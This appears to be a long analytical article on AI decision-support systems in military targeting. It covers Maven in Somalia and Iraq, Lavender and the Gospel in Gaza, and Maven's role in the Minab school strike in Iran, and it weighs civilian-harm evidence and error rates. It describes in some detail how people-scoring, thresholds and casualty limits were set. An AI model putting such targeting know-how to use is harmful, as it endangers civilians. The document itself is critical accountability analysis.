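People made similar mistakes without the software. On 11 May 2017, seven months before Maven arrived, the US-led coalition struck a vehicle because of how fast it was moving. A declassified document that Airwars examined shows that both people killed were children. A fair test of Maven would have to compare its mistakes with those people made without it.

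### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven reached Baledogle. The Intercept's version is Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny gives the counts for the two years on either side of December 2017, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

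| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths come from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. It is uncertain whether the risk per strike rose, because the shares in the last row correspond to about 9 strikes before and a little over 30 after. With numbers this small, chance would fairly often produce such a gap between the shares even if the risk had not changed.

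Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support this conclusion, but they also provide no evidence that Maven increased harm. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures.

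The most obvious other factor is a change in the rules. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The Nation reports that US forces could now attack anyone they deemed a member of the insurgent group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. It also reports that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The White House would not confirm the change, and US Africa Command (AFRICOM) objected to a retired general's account of the new standards, according to The Intercept (2019).

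The timing fits this explanation quite well. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose work is archived on Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* page, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times the previous year's number. Maven was in Somalia for less than two months of that year. Civilians were also dying under the new rules before Maven arrived. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) investigated a strike in October 2017 and another on 12 November that killed three men who had gone to irrigate farmland. Amnesty attributed the November deaths to the military's broader mandate.

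The looser rules were therefore in force for about nine of the 24 months in the "before" column and for all of the "after" column, so this comparison would show more harm after December 2017 even if Maven had never existed. Strike numbers have also jumped more recently, from 10 in 2024 to 124 in 2025 (Sampson, 2026, *US military seeks cultural advisors in Somalia amid regional strikes*). Maven's arrival eight years earlier cannot explain that increase.

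Maven could still have increased the number of strikes, because its purpose was to find more targets and speed up targeting. It may have worked together with the looser rules for commanders, which allow more strikes only if someone finds people to strike. Early versions of the software also came to Somalia partly because mistakes there carried less risk for the programme. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. But the lowest accuracy figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, so the training data already covered its terrain.

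### Data that could separate Maven from the looser rules

Monthly counts could help show whether the looser rules or Maven caused the rise. If the rules caused it, it should begin in the spring of 2017, and if Maven did, there should be a further rise after December. Airwars dates its incidents, so researchers could try this now, although a few deadly strikes could dominate any single month. They could also compare a country with looser rules but no Maven. Yemen in 2018 might serve, but only if the Pentagon disclosed when it began using the software there.

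A stronger test would need military records of each strike that show whether an algorithm first detected the target, which version it was, what other evidence analysts had, which rules applied, and whether the people hit were the people intended. Researchers could then compare strikes under the same rules with and without Maven. This comparison could still mislead if, for example, analysts used Maven mainly for moving vehicles and older methods for buildings. Maven's strikes would then probably have more errors because the targets were harder.

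A test on recorded video would avoid that problem. One group of analysts could review footage with Maven's detections and another could review the same footage without them, in cases where investigators later established who was present. This would measure the software's effect on analysts' judgement without putting anyone at risk, but it would not measure the effect on how many strikes commanders order.

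The military could do at least some of this work. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, the 2022 study by Lewis and Ilachinski, drew on a review of thousands of incidents in Somalia and four other countries to identify the specific ways civilian harm came about. In one incident, a pilot wrongly linked information about a threat to a location where there were civilians and friendly troops. A similar review could cover the software's role if the incident files recorded it.

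### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In late January 2024 a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three US troops. On the night of 2 February the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, in attacks aimed at Iranian-backed militias and forces aligned with the Iraqi government. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, heard the noise and stepped out of his home in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. A missile hit a parked car a few metres from him and killed him. His brother Anmar, a nurse, told Airwars that the family needed two days to gather his remains.

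Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets of that night's strikes. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. Airwars considers this the first time the US military publicly acknowledged using AI in individual strikes.

The official death toll changed over the following year and a half. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that in late 2024 the military judged it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, while the Defense Department confirmed one death, that of an adult man, in a July 2025 report. An Air Force general expressed condolences to the family in a two-line letter dated 29 January 2025, but did not explain the strike or explicitly accept responsibility for it. Anmar says the family received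 no payment from the United States, and CENTCOM declined to comment on this. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to the house.

When reporters asked in 2026 whether AI had caused the mistake, a CENTCOM spokesperson said a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". CENTCOM also said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. It added that analysts had vetted the target and estimated collateral damage without error and followed the rules of engagement.

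Airwars calls the two statements apparently contradictory. They could both be true, but only if the first means very little, since investigators who do not ask whether software helped to select a target will find no indication that it did. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. Jessica Dorsey, the Utrecht law professor who co-wrote the work on targeting law discussed earlier, told The Independent that CENTCOM's answer implies that it does not keep records of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind a strike. The records may also exist but have been off limits to the people answering the reporters, or something they could not discuss, which would leave the family knowing just as little.

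Even a clear record of AI use would not show what went wrong. Maven might have flagged the wrong car. It might have flagged the right one, and the failure was that nobody foresaw someone coming out of a house to see what was happening. Or an analyst may have chosen the car without any help from Maven. Only a false positive by the software would strictly be an AI error. Moore's statement about the whole wave of strikes does not show that this happened in al-Qaim, so Airwars was right to phrase its headline as a question.

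### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

The error rate for AI-assisted strikes is the share that hit the wrong person or place. The February 2024 wave shows how little of the data needed to calculate it is available. If Maven helped with all 85 targets and al-Rawi's death is the only civilian death, one strike in 85, or 1.2%, killed a civilian. The figure could be zero if his strike was not among the assisted ones, or higher if the reports that up to five militia medical workers died are correct. These rates would measure civilian deaths rather than mistaken identifications, since a strike can kill a bystander near a correctly chosen target or hit a wrongly chosen one that is empty.

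Outsiders do not know the fraction's denominator because the military rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the numerator depends on who counts civilian deaths. In 2019, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported AFRICOM's claim that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians, while Amnesty alleged 14 deaths in five strikes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, compared with five that the US military has confirmed. Airwars' own counts also differ. The four years in the Maven comparison include at least 104 deaths, more than the page's minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the two counts probably use different criteria for including an incident.

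Investigations seldom fill these gaps. In the Pentagon casualty files that The New York Times obtained, efforts to identify root causes were rare. Investigators who do find a cause may not publish how it arose. CENTCOM admitted that in 2023 it mistook a Syrian civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, for an al-Qaeda target and killed him, but it classified many of the findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether software played any part in the mistake.

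The same gap weakens the case for Maven, because supporters cannot show that it reduces civilian deaths any more than critics can show that it increases them. The AI researcher Gary Marcus argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will really know whether AI is helping or hurting until the military studies its effect on collateral damage. The gap also means that commanders cannot learn much from past strikes. If a model tends to mistake farm lorries for rocket launchers in one region, analysts can discover the pattern only by connecting several mistaken strikes to that model.

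Keeping such records looks feasible. Whitworth said in 2025 that the NGA used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. If that label stayed attached when a product became part of a target file, an investigator could see within minutes whether AI had contributed to a strike. The investigator would still have to find out who had been hit to determine whether the AI was right.

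## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 240, and Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. Israeli intelligence officers described the software used in this campaign to journalists, so outsiders know more about it than about Maven's part in any American strike. The Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) recommends buildings to attack. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Both are decision support systems because neither launches a weapon.

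Most of the detail comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) and *‘Lavender’* (2024). The magazine is a left-leaning Israeli publication and worked with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Neither investigation names its sources, and the Israeli military disputes much of what the sources said.

### The Gospel and the supply of targets

Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the Israeli air force, attacking 100 to 200 targets a day, had run out of targets of military value in Gaza after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2019 the army created a division of several hundred people to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the division generated 100 targets a day in the fighting of May 2021, whereas staff had at times produced 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026)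 calculates an increase of 72,900% from these figures and rightly adds that they are rates of target production, not of attack.

Little is publicly known about how the Gospel works. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks it probably uses the same learning method as Lavender. The Gospel's recommendations reportedly cover ordinary military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected fighters and what the army calls "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings such as banks and universities. Officers who had worked on power targets said the purpose of striking them was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. By the army's count, power targets made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days of the war. The air force's chief of staff said the attacks all had a legitimate military target.

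One officer described looking for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas. If the Gospel recommends such a building as a target, it may have correctly identified a link to Hamas, but commanders make the decision to bring down the other floors.

Israel also bombed faster than in earlier conflicts. It struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021 and at most 122 a day in 2014. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the total had passed 22,000 by mid-December. It also reports the military's claim that the Gospel finds enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The totals do not show how many targets the software proposed. A member of the targeting division said that staff were judged on how many targets they generated, which gave them little reason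 to reject a bad one.

### How Lavender scores people

Six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war described Lavender to +972 Magazine. They said it rates almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents on a scale from 1 to 100.

In a 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabeled learning. The developers have labels only for people they already suspect, whereas ordinary training would also use people labelled as civilians. Everyone else is unlabelled, and this group is mostly civilians but also includes unidentified fighters. The program looks for features that the labelled people share and gives high scores to unlabelled people who have them.

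This suits an army searching for unknown fighters. But the data contain no confirmed civilians, so developers cannot use them to count how many civilians the program flags. They have to investigate a sample of the flagged people by other means.

Nobody outside the military knows which features Lavender uses. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, lists some features for a similar machine, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These habits might single out a fighter in peacetime, but once bombing has driven most families from their homes, many civilians also move repeatedly and borrow each other's phones.

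The training labels were also doubtful. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers. He did not consider these employees militants. A program trained on their calls and contacts will tend to give high scores to other people with civilian jobs.

### From a score to a strike

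The army had reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, according to the officers. Someone would cross-check the evidence of a suspect's rank, find his address and work out when he was at home. After 7 October, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a human target. It had not routinely tracked junior members, and Lavender supplied their names.

For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found that it had correctly identified people's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. From then on, officers said, they had to treat its classification much like an order and did not need to examine the raw intelligence. People chose the score at which someone became a potential target. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on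 days with too few targets, they attacked people with lower scores. At its peak, Lavender's list held about 37,000 people.

B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the suspect was a man, which he could tell from the voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was presumably a mistake. This check could not distinguish a civilian man from a fighter. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Comparing the voice with a recording of the suspect might have caught some of these mistakes, but the officers said they checked only the suspect's sex.

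The next step was to find the man at home, using a program called "Where's Daddy?" that tracked suspects and alerted an officer when one entered his family's house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. It also warned that a phone's location does not establish where its owner is. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling.

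Before approving a strike, officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a preset limit. Officers gave different figures for the limit for a junior suspect in the first weeks, either 15 or 20. B. said it fell to five after a week and later rose again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths when targeting some senior commanders.

According to +972 Magazine, software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If that share was half, a house of ten counted as five, so the army could bomb it under a limit of five even if all ten people were still inside. Officers rarely watched the house to check how many people were there. One recalled a strike on a building where several families were hiding together without the army's knowledge.

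Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save more expensive ones. Such a bomb could bring down a whole house. The attack could also come long after the alert. In one case the suspect was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed at 3 a.m., by which time he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. The army also stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior suspects, so it often did not know whether it had killed the suspect.

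Many news organisations have repeated these figures, but largely from the same six people. The magazine shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, and Ynetnews summarised The Guardian's version. The New York Times later investigated the loosened rules itself, and Palestina Komitee's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* summarises its findings. The summary also describes an unproven AI system for finding targets, a crude statistical model of civilian risk and strikes several hours after the last sighting of the target. It therefore supports the account of the later steps better than it supports the figures of 37,000, 10% or 20 seconds.

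The officers also disagree about dates. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs. If so, it was ending at about the time others say the army first approved Lavender's lists for general use. Another officer said the great expansion of the list came a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The number of strikes that followed from Lavender depends heavily on which account is right.

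### The 37,000 names and the 10% error

If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly identified, about 3,700 did not belong there. This is a count of names, not deaths. By 10 November Israel had struck 15,000 targets of every kind, including tunnels and tower blocks, so it had probably not attacked most of the people Lavender flagged.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. Ten officers could finish in about 21 hours each. If each review took an hour, the same ten would need about a year of ten-hour days. An army that wanted to investigate every name properly would have had to find many more analysts or attack far fewer people.

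The 90% figure measures precision, so it already reflects how rare fighters are in the population. But it holds only for the names, date and threshold of the sample. Even if the sample was random and had 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list.

The definition of a member could matter much more. Suppose reviewers accept 270 of 300 names as correct, including 45 police officers or rescue workers on the Hamas government's payroll. The army would record an error rate of 10%, but counting only members of the military wing would leave 225 correct names and an error rate of 25%. The officers say the sample tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza, so its government employees could have been counted as correct. B. said that the army at times defined an operative more broadly, and the list then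 included many police and civil defence staff.

Lowering the threshold also adds people the system is less sure about. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them, or 2,000, are wrongly identified. Lowering it might add 17,000 names with an error rate of 30%, or 5,100 more mistakes. The error rate for the whole list would then be 19%, although the original test was sound. The error rate is likely to rise in this way whenever the scores are at all informative.

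It is also unclear how the reviewers decided which names were correct. If they relied on the phone records that had produced the score, they would have confirmed some of its mistakes. Checking the names against captured membership lists or prisoners' testimony would have been a stronger test.

### The Israeli military's account

The military gave its fullest reply at the time in a statement that The Guardian printed as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, so that analysts have up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It denies that the database is a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It also says that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one.

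The military says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions. According to the military, commanders then weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm, using the information available beforehand, and munitions are chosen to suit the building and its surroundings. It defends unguided bombs as standard in developed armies because aircraft systems calculate a precise release point. It also says that a clear majority of the munitions it uses are guided. It blames Hamas for placing fighters in homes, hospitals and schools, and the officers confirmed some of this.

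UPI (2024) reported that Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, also defended Lavender as a tool for collecting and analysing information. In a further explanation published in June 2024, summarised in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, the military said that an authorised officer must approve a target after the analyst's investigation, and that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes".

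| | The officers | The military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people by their resemblance to known members | Cross-references intelligence; no AI predicts who is a terrorist |
| Status of the names | Treated as targets once over the threshold | Not a list of people it may attack |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, for sex only | Independent examination by an analyst |
| Civilian deaths | Fixed limit for all junior suspects | Individual assessment for each target |
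| Weapons | Unguided bombs for junior suspects | Chosen for each target, mostly guided |
| Attacks on homes | The first option | No policy of killing tens of thousands of people at home |

Some of these statements are compatible, because the military mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. An analyst who listened for a man's voice may have formally met the requirement for an "independent examination". The claim about weapons could also be true overall. According to a US intelligence estimate that CNN reported in December 2023, about 45% of the munitions Israel's air force had used in Gaza were unguided, so a small majority were guided. The estimate does not show which bombs were used against junior suspects.

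The military's denial that any AI predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In his lecture, the Unit 8200 officer said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The military may consider such a score information for an analyst rather than an identification, or the lecture may have been about a different tool. Neither possibility explains what the scores were for, if not to help identify people.

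The statement contains no figures for the length of a review, the number of names or the rate of error, so it cannot be compared with the officers' numbers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but argues that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy. The military could resolve much of this uncertainty with its own logs, if they record how long each analyst spent on a name and which documents the analyst opened.

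### Machine errors and human choices

One officer, A., gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If the army bombs the house and everyone dies, ten of the eleven dead are civilians, even though the software identified the man correctly.

Civilians can die because Lavender misidentifies a man as a fighter or because the army bombs a correctly identified fighter at home. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 homes, each containing one flagged man and five civilians, and everyone inside dies. If Lavender was wrong about 100 of the men, the strikes kill 5,100 civilians. Of these, 600 die because of the mistaken identifications (the 100 men and the 500 people who lived with them). The other 4,500 die beside correctly identified fighters. A list without errors would prevent about 12% of the civilian deaths. If the army instead attacked the same 1,000 men away from their families, with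 the same errors in the list, it would kill 100 civilians.

Most of the harm in this example comes from the decision to attack people at home and the number of civilian deaths the army accepted. Commanders made those decisions, and they also chose the threshold and the weapon. New Lines Magazine reconstructed five Israeli strikes on Beirut and found that one had confined the blast to the room the target was in. His wife and child survived. A commentator quoted in the article attributed this to luck, and such a strike may need intelligence and munitions that were not available for thousands of junior suspects in Gaza. The strike does show that Israeli forces could at least sometimes choose the size of the explosion.

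The software matters even when it makes no mistakes, because an army can't bomb the homes of thousands of junior fighters without a list of names. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock says that everyone in Gaza has a score and everyone above the threshold becomes a target. If so, whoever sets the threshold also decides roughly how many people the army will try to kill. Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argue that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law.

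Political pressure could have produced much the same bombing without Lavender. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber, relays a newer +972 inquiry. Its headline calls the Israeli army genocidal, so it is a hostile source. The article reports that 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000 and told him to flatten buildings with whatever he had. If this is accurate, the demand for more targets came before the army's wide use of Lavender.

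Some officers defended the system. One said that in wartime nobody could spend hours on a junior suspect and that the army had to accept some mistakes. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because the machine "did it coldly". His point is reasonable for the scoring, since anger can distort how a person reads the evidence. But people who had lost friends were still deciding how low to set the threshold and how many civilians could die with each suspect. B. himself called the atmosphere at the start vindictive.

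### Later evidence and the overall death toll

In August 2025 a further joint investigation, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, reported figures from a classified military intelligence database. The database named 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army listed 8,900 of them as dead, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably. Gaza's Health Ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. If all 8,900 are among the 53,000, the remaining 44,100, or 83%, were not fighters named in the database.

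The true civilian share could be lower, because the database omits fighters whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. It could also be higher, because studies suggest the ministry's total is too low. The military confirmed that the database exists. In its first reply, the military did not dispute the findings, but three weeks later it asked to rephrase the reply and called the figures incorrect without giving others.

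The 83% civilian share of deaths is not an error rate for Lavender, because it covers 19 months of war and every cause of death in the ministry's count, including ground fire. The officers describe mass attacks on junior suspects only in the first weeks. The army also changed its rules as it expanded its use of AI, so there is no period with the new rules and the old methods for comparison. Even in the simplified example of 1,000 bombed homes, the civilian share barely depends on the software's accuracy. Civilians are 85% of the dead if 10% of the men are wrongly identified and 83% if none are.

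More testimony appeared in 2026 in *Naza*, a documentary in which Israeli soldiers describe the army's methods in Gaza. It won the special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September. One of its directors, Yuval Abraham, wrote the Lavender investigation, so the film may add new witnesses but is not the work of a separate reporting team. According to TRT Haber's summary of the newer inquiry, when the army killed someone an algorithm had flagged, it recorded that person as a terrorist. Such records could not show whether the algorithm had flagged someone wrongly.

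The named database might allow a better test. Sources said that the army had compiled it from the armed groups' internal documents, though the journalists could not verify this. Investigators could check each of the 37,000 names against those documents and count the matches separately for high and low scores. Some fighters would be missing from the documents and some listed members might have left, so the result would still need checking by hand. But the test would use far more names than the original sample, and evidence that did not come from anyone's phone.

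## The Minab school strike

The United States hit a school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, in a building that American analysts had listed years earlier as a military site. Lavender reportedly suggested people whom analysts did not yet know about, but in Minab no algorithm needed to find the building or guess who was inside. People made the original mistake, and the dispute is over whether AI helped turn it into a strike.

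On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the mistake is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on interviews with officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation. They asked for anonymity and said they could share only part of what they knew. The Pentagon had still not released the investigation's report in October 2026, and top officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

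### The morning of the strike and the number of dead

At 10:15 that morning, Iranian state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The American news agency AP (2026) reports that a father who lived nearby went at once to collect his ten-year-old son. He offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, but they said their own father was on the way. Ten minutes later, the boy's father was heading to the supermarket when he heard the explosions. AP's analysis of satellite images shows damage to at least five buildings in the compound that the school shared with a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

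Counts of the dead differ. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists them as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Other Iranian figures are higher. Officials spoke of at least 175 dead in March, and in July Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quoted a state media figure of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor's count is easier to check because it separates the victims into groups, though it also comes from a government at war with the United States. It includes three fewer children than Bloomberg's count, possibly because searchers never found the remains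 of three missing children.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and noted that no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. A video that the newspaper verified shows a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school. The Washington Post (2026) and Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, confirmed the main points with their own sources. The sources for all three reports may have been describing the same preliminary findings, so their agreement is stronger evidence of what the inquiry found than of what happened.

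### How an old record became a target

The school building once belonged to the naval base. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, labelled it a military target. Just Security traces the label to the time when the building was part of the base, so it may have been correct then.

Over the following years, the watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The New York Times dates the fence between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest that the new walls and entrances were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Livingstone (2026) notes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school also had a website and was active on social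 media.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital tool. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remarks never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but none updated the database.

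Neglect of this kind seems to have been common. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database, MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former DIA analyst who told a Sky documentary that records often went years without review, although internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that their superiors considered this acceptable.

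The DIA's priorities also played a part. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and had historically given Iran's navy less attention. Trump then made the navy a main target of the war, so planners may suddenly have depended on some of the records that analysts had maintained least.

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Analysts could not update all the information in time, according to CNN reporting cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Officials involved in the investigation said that staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System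 with its old classification and that it became one of the recommended first-day targets.

Officers at CENTCOM created the coordinates from the DIA's data, which they were responsible for checking. When that data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An optional procedure called target vetting also tests the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began vetting for this site, and that a former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

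According to Semafor, human reviewers would normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for computer vision to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so before the Minab strike, or who gave the final approval.

Outsiders can check some of this account for themselves, but much of it depends on people describing an unreleased investigation.

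| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The school was separate from the base by 2017 | Commercial satellite images |
| American missiles hit the school | Satellite images, video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door, unnamed officials |
| An analyst recorded changes in 2019 | Unnamed people familiar with the investigation |
| The site came out of Maven as a first-day target | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation |
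| Some staff expected Maven to flag old data | The same officials |
| No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | The same officials |
| CENTCOM vetted the intelligence behind the target | Unknown |

The DIA almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen reports that by early July nobody had asked it to do so for Minab. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The official also said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which agrees with Bloomberg's account.

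### The pace of the first day and the missing reviewers

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven, according to people involved in the investigation. That figure covers drawing up the list, and nobody has published how long anyone spent verifying the school or any other target on it.

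A thorough check of the list may have been possible. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working at the military's regional and other commands. In a ten-hour day, 100 analysts could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets. A day's delay would have mattered little for a building that had stood in the same place for years. But this check would have required the list to be settled a day in advance, and the officials describe planners still finalising targets under pressure at the end of February.

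The Pentagon had also lost most of its civilian harm mitigation specialists, who foresee, reduce and investigate such harm. The Biden administration expanded this work after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The department hired about 166 people for it, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that staffing across several teams fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one.

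Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that the strike was a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality over legality. Bloomberg's account, however, leaves open whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

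At ten minutes a target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours. Ten people could do it in 17 hours each, while one person would need about 21 eight-hour days. Restoring the staff would have helped only if planners had shown them the list. An analyst building a target asks what a site does for the enemy, whereas these specialists could have mapped which civilians live, work or study around it. A school with a website would be hard to miss in that kind of search.

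### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how US forces used Maven. The system combined data feeds, identified the friendly unit best placed to hit a target, and proposed munitions and a direction of attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaced "eight or nine systems" and let commanders go from identifying a target to attacking it in one program. The White House said the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In March, while the Minab inquiry was starting, the Pentagon made Maven an official programme of record and pressed every military branch to adopt it by September.

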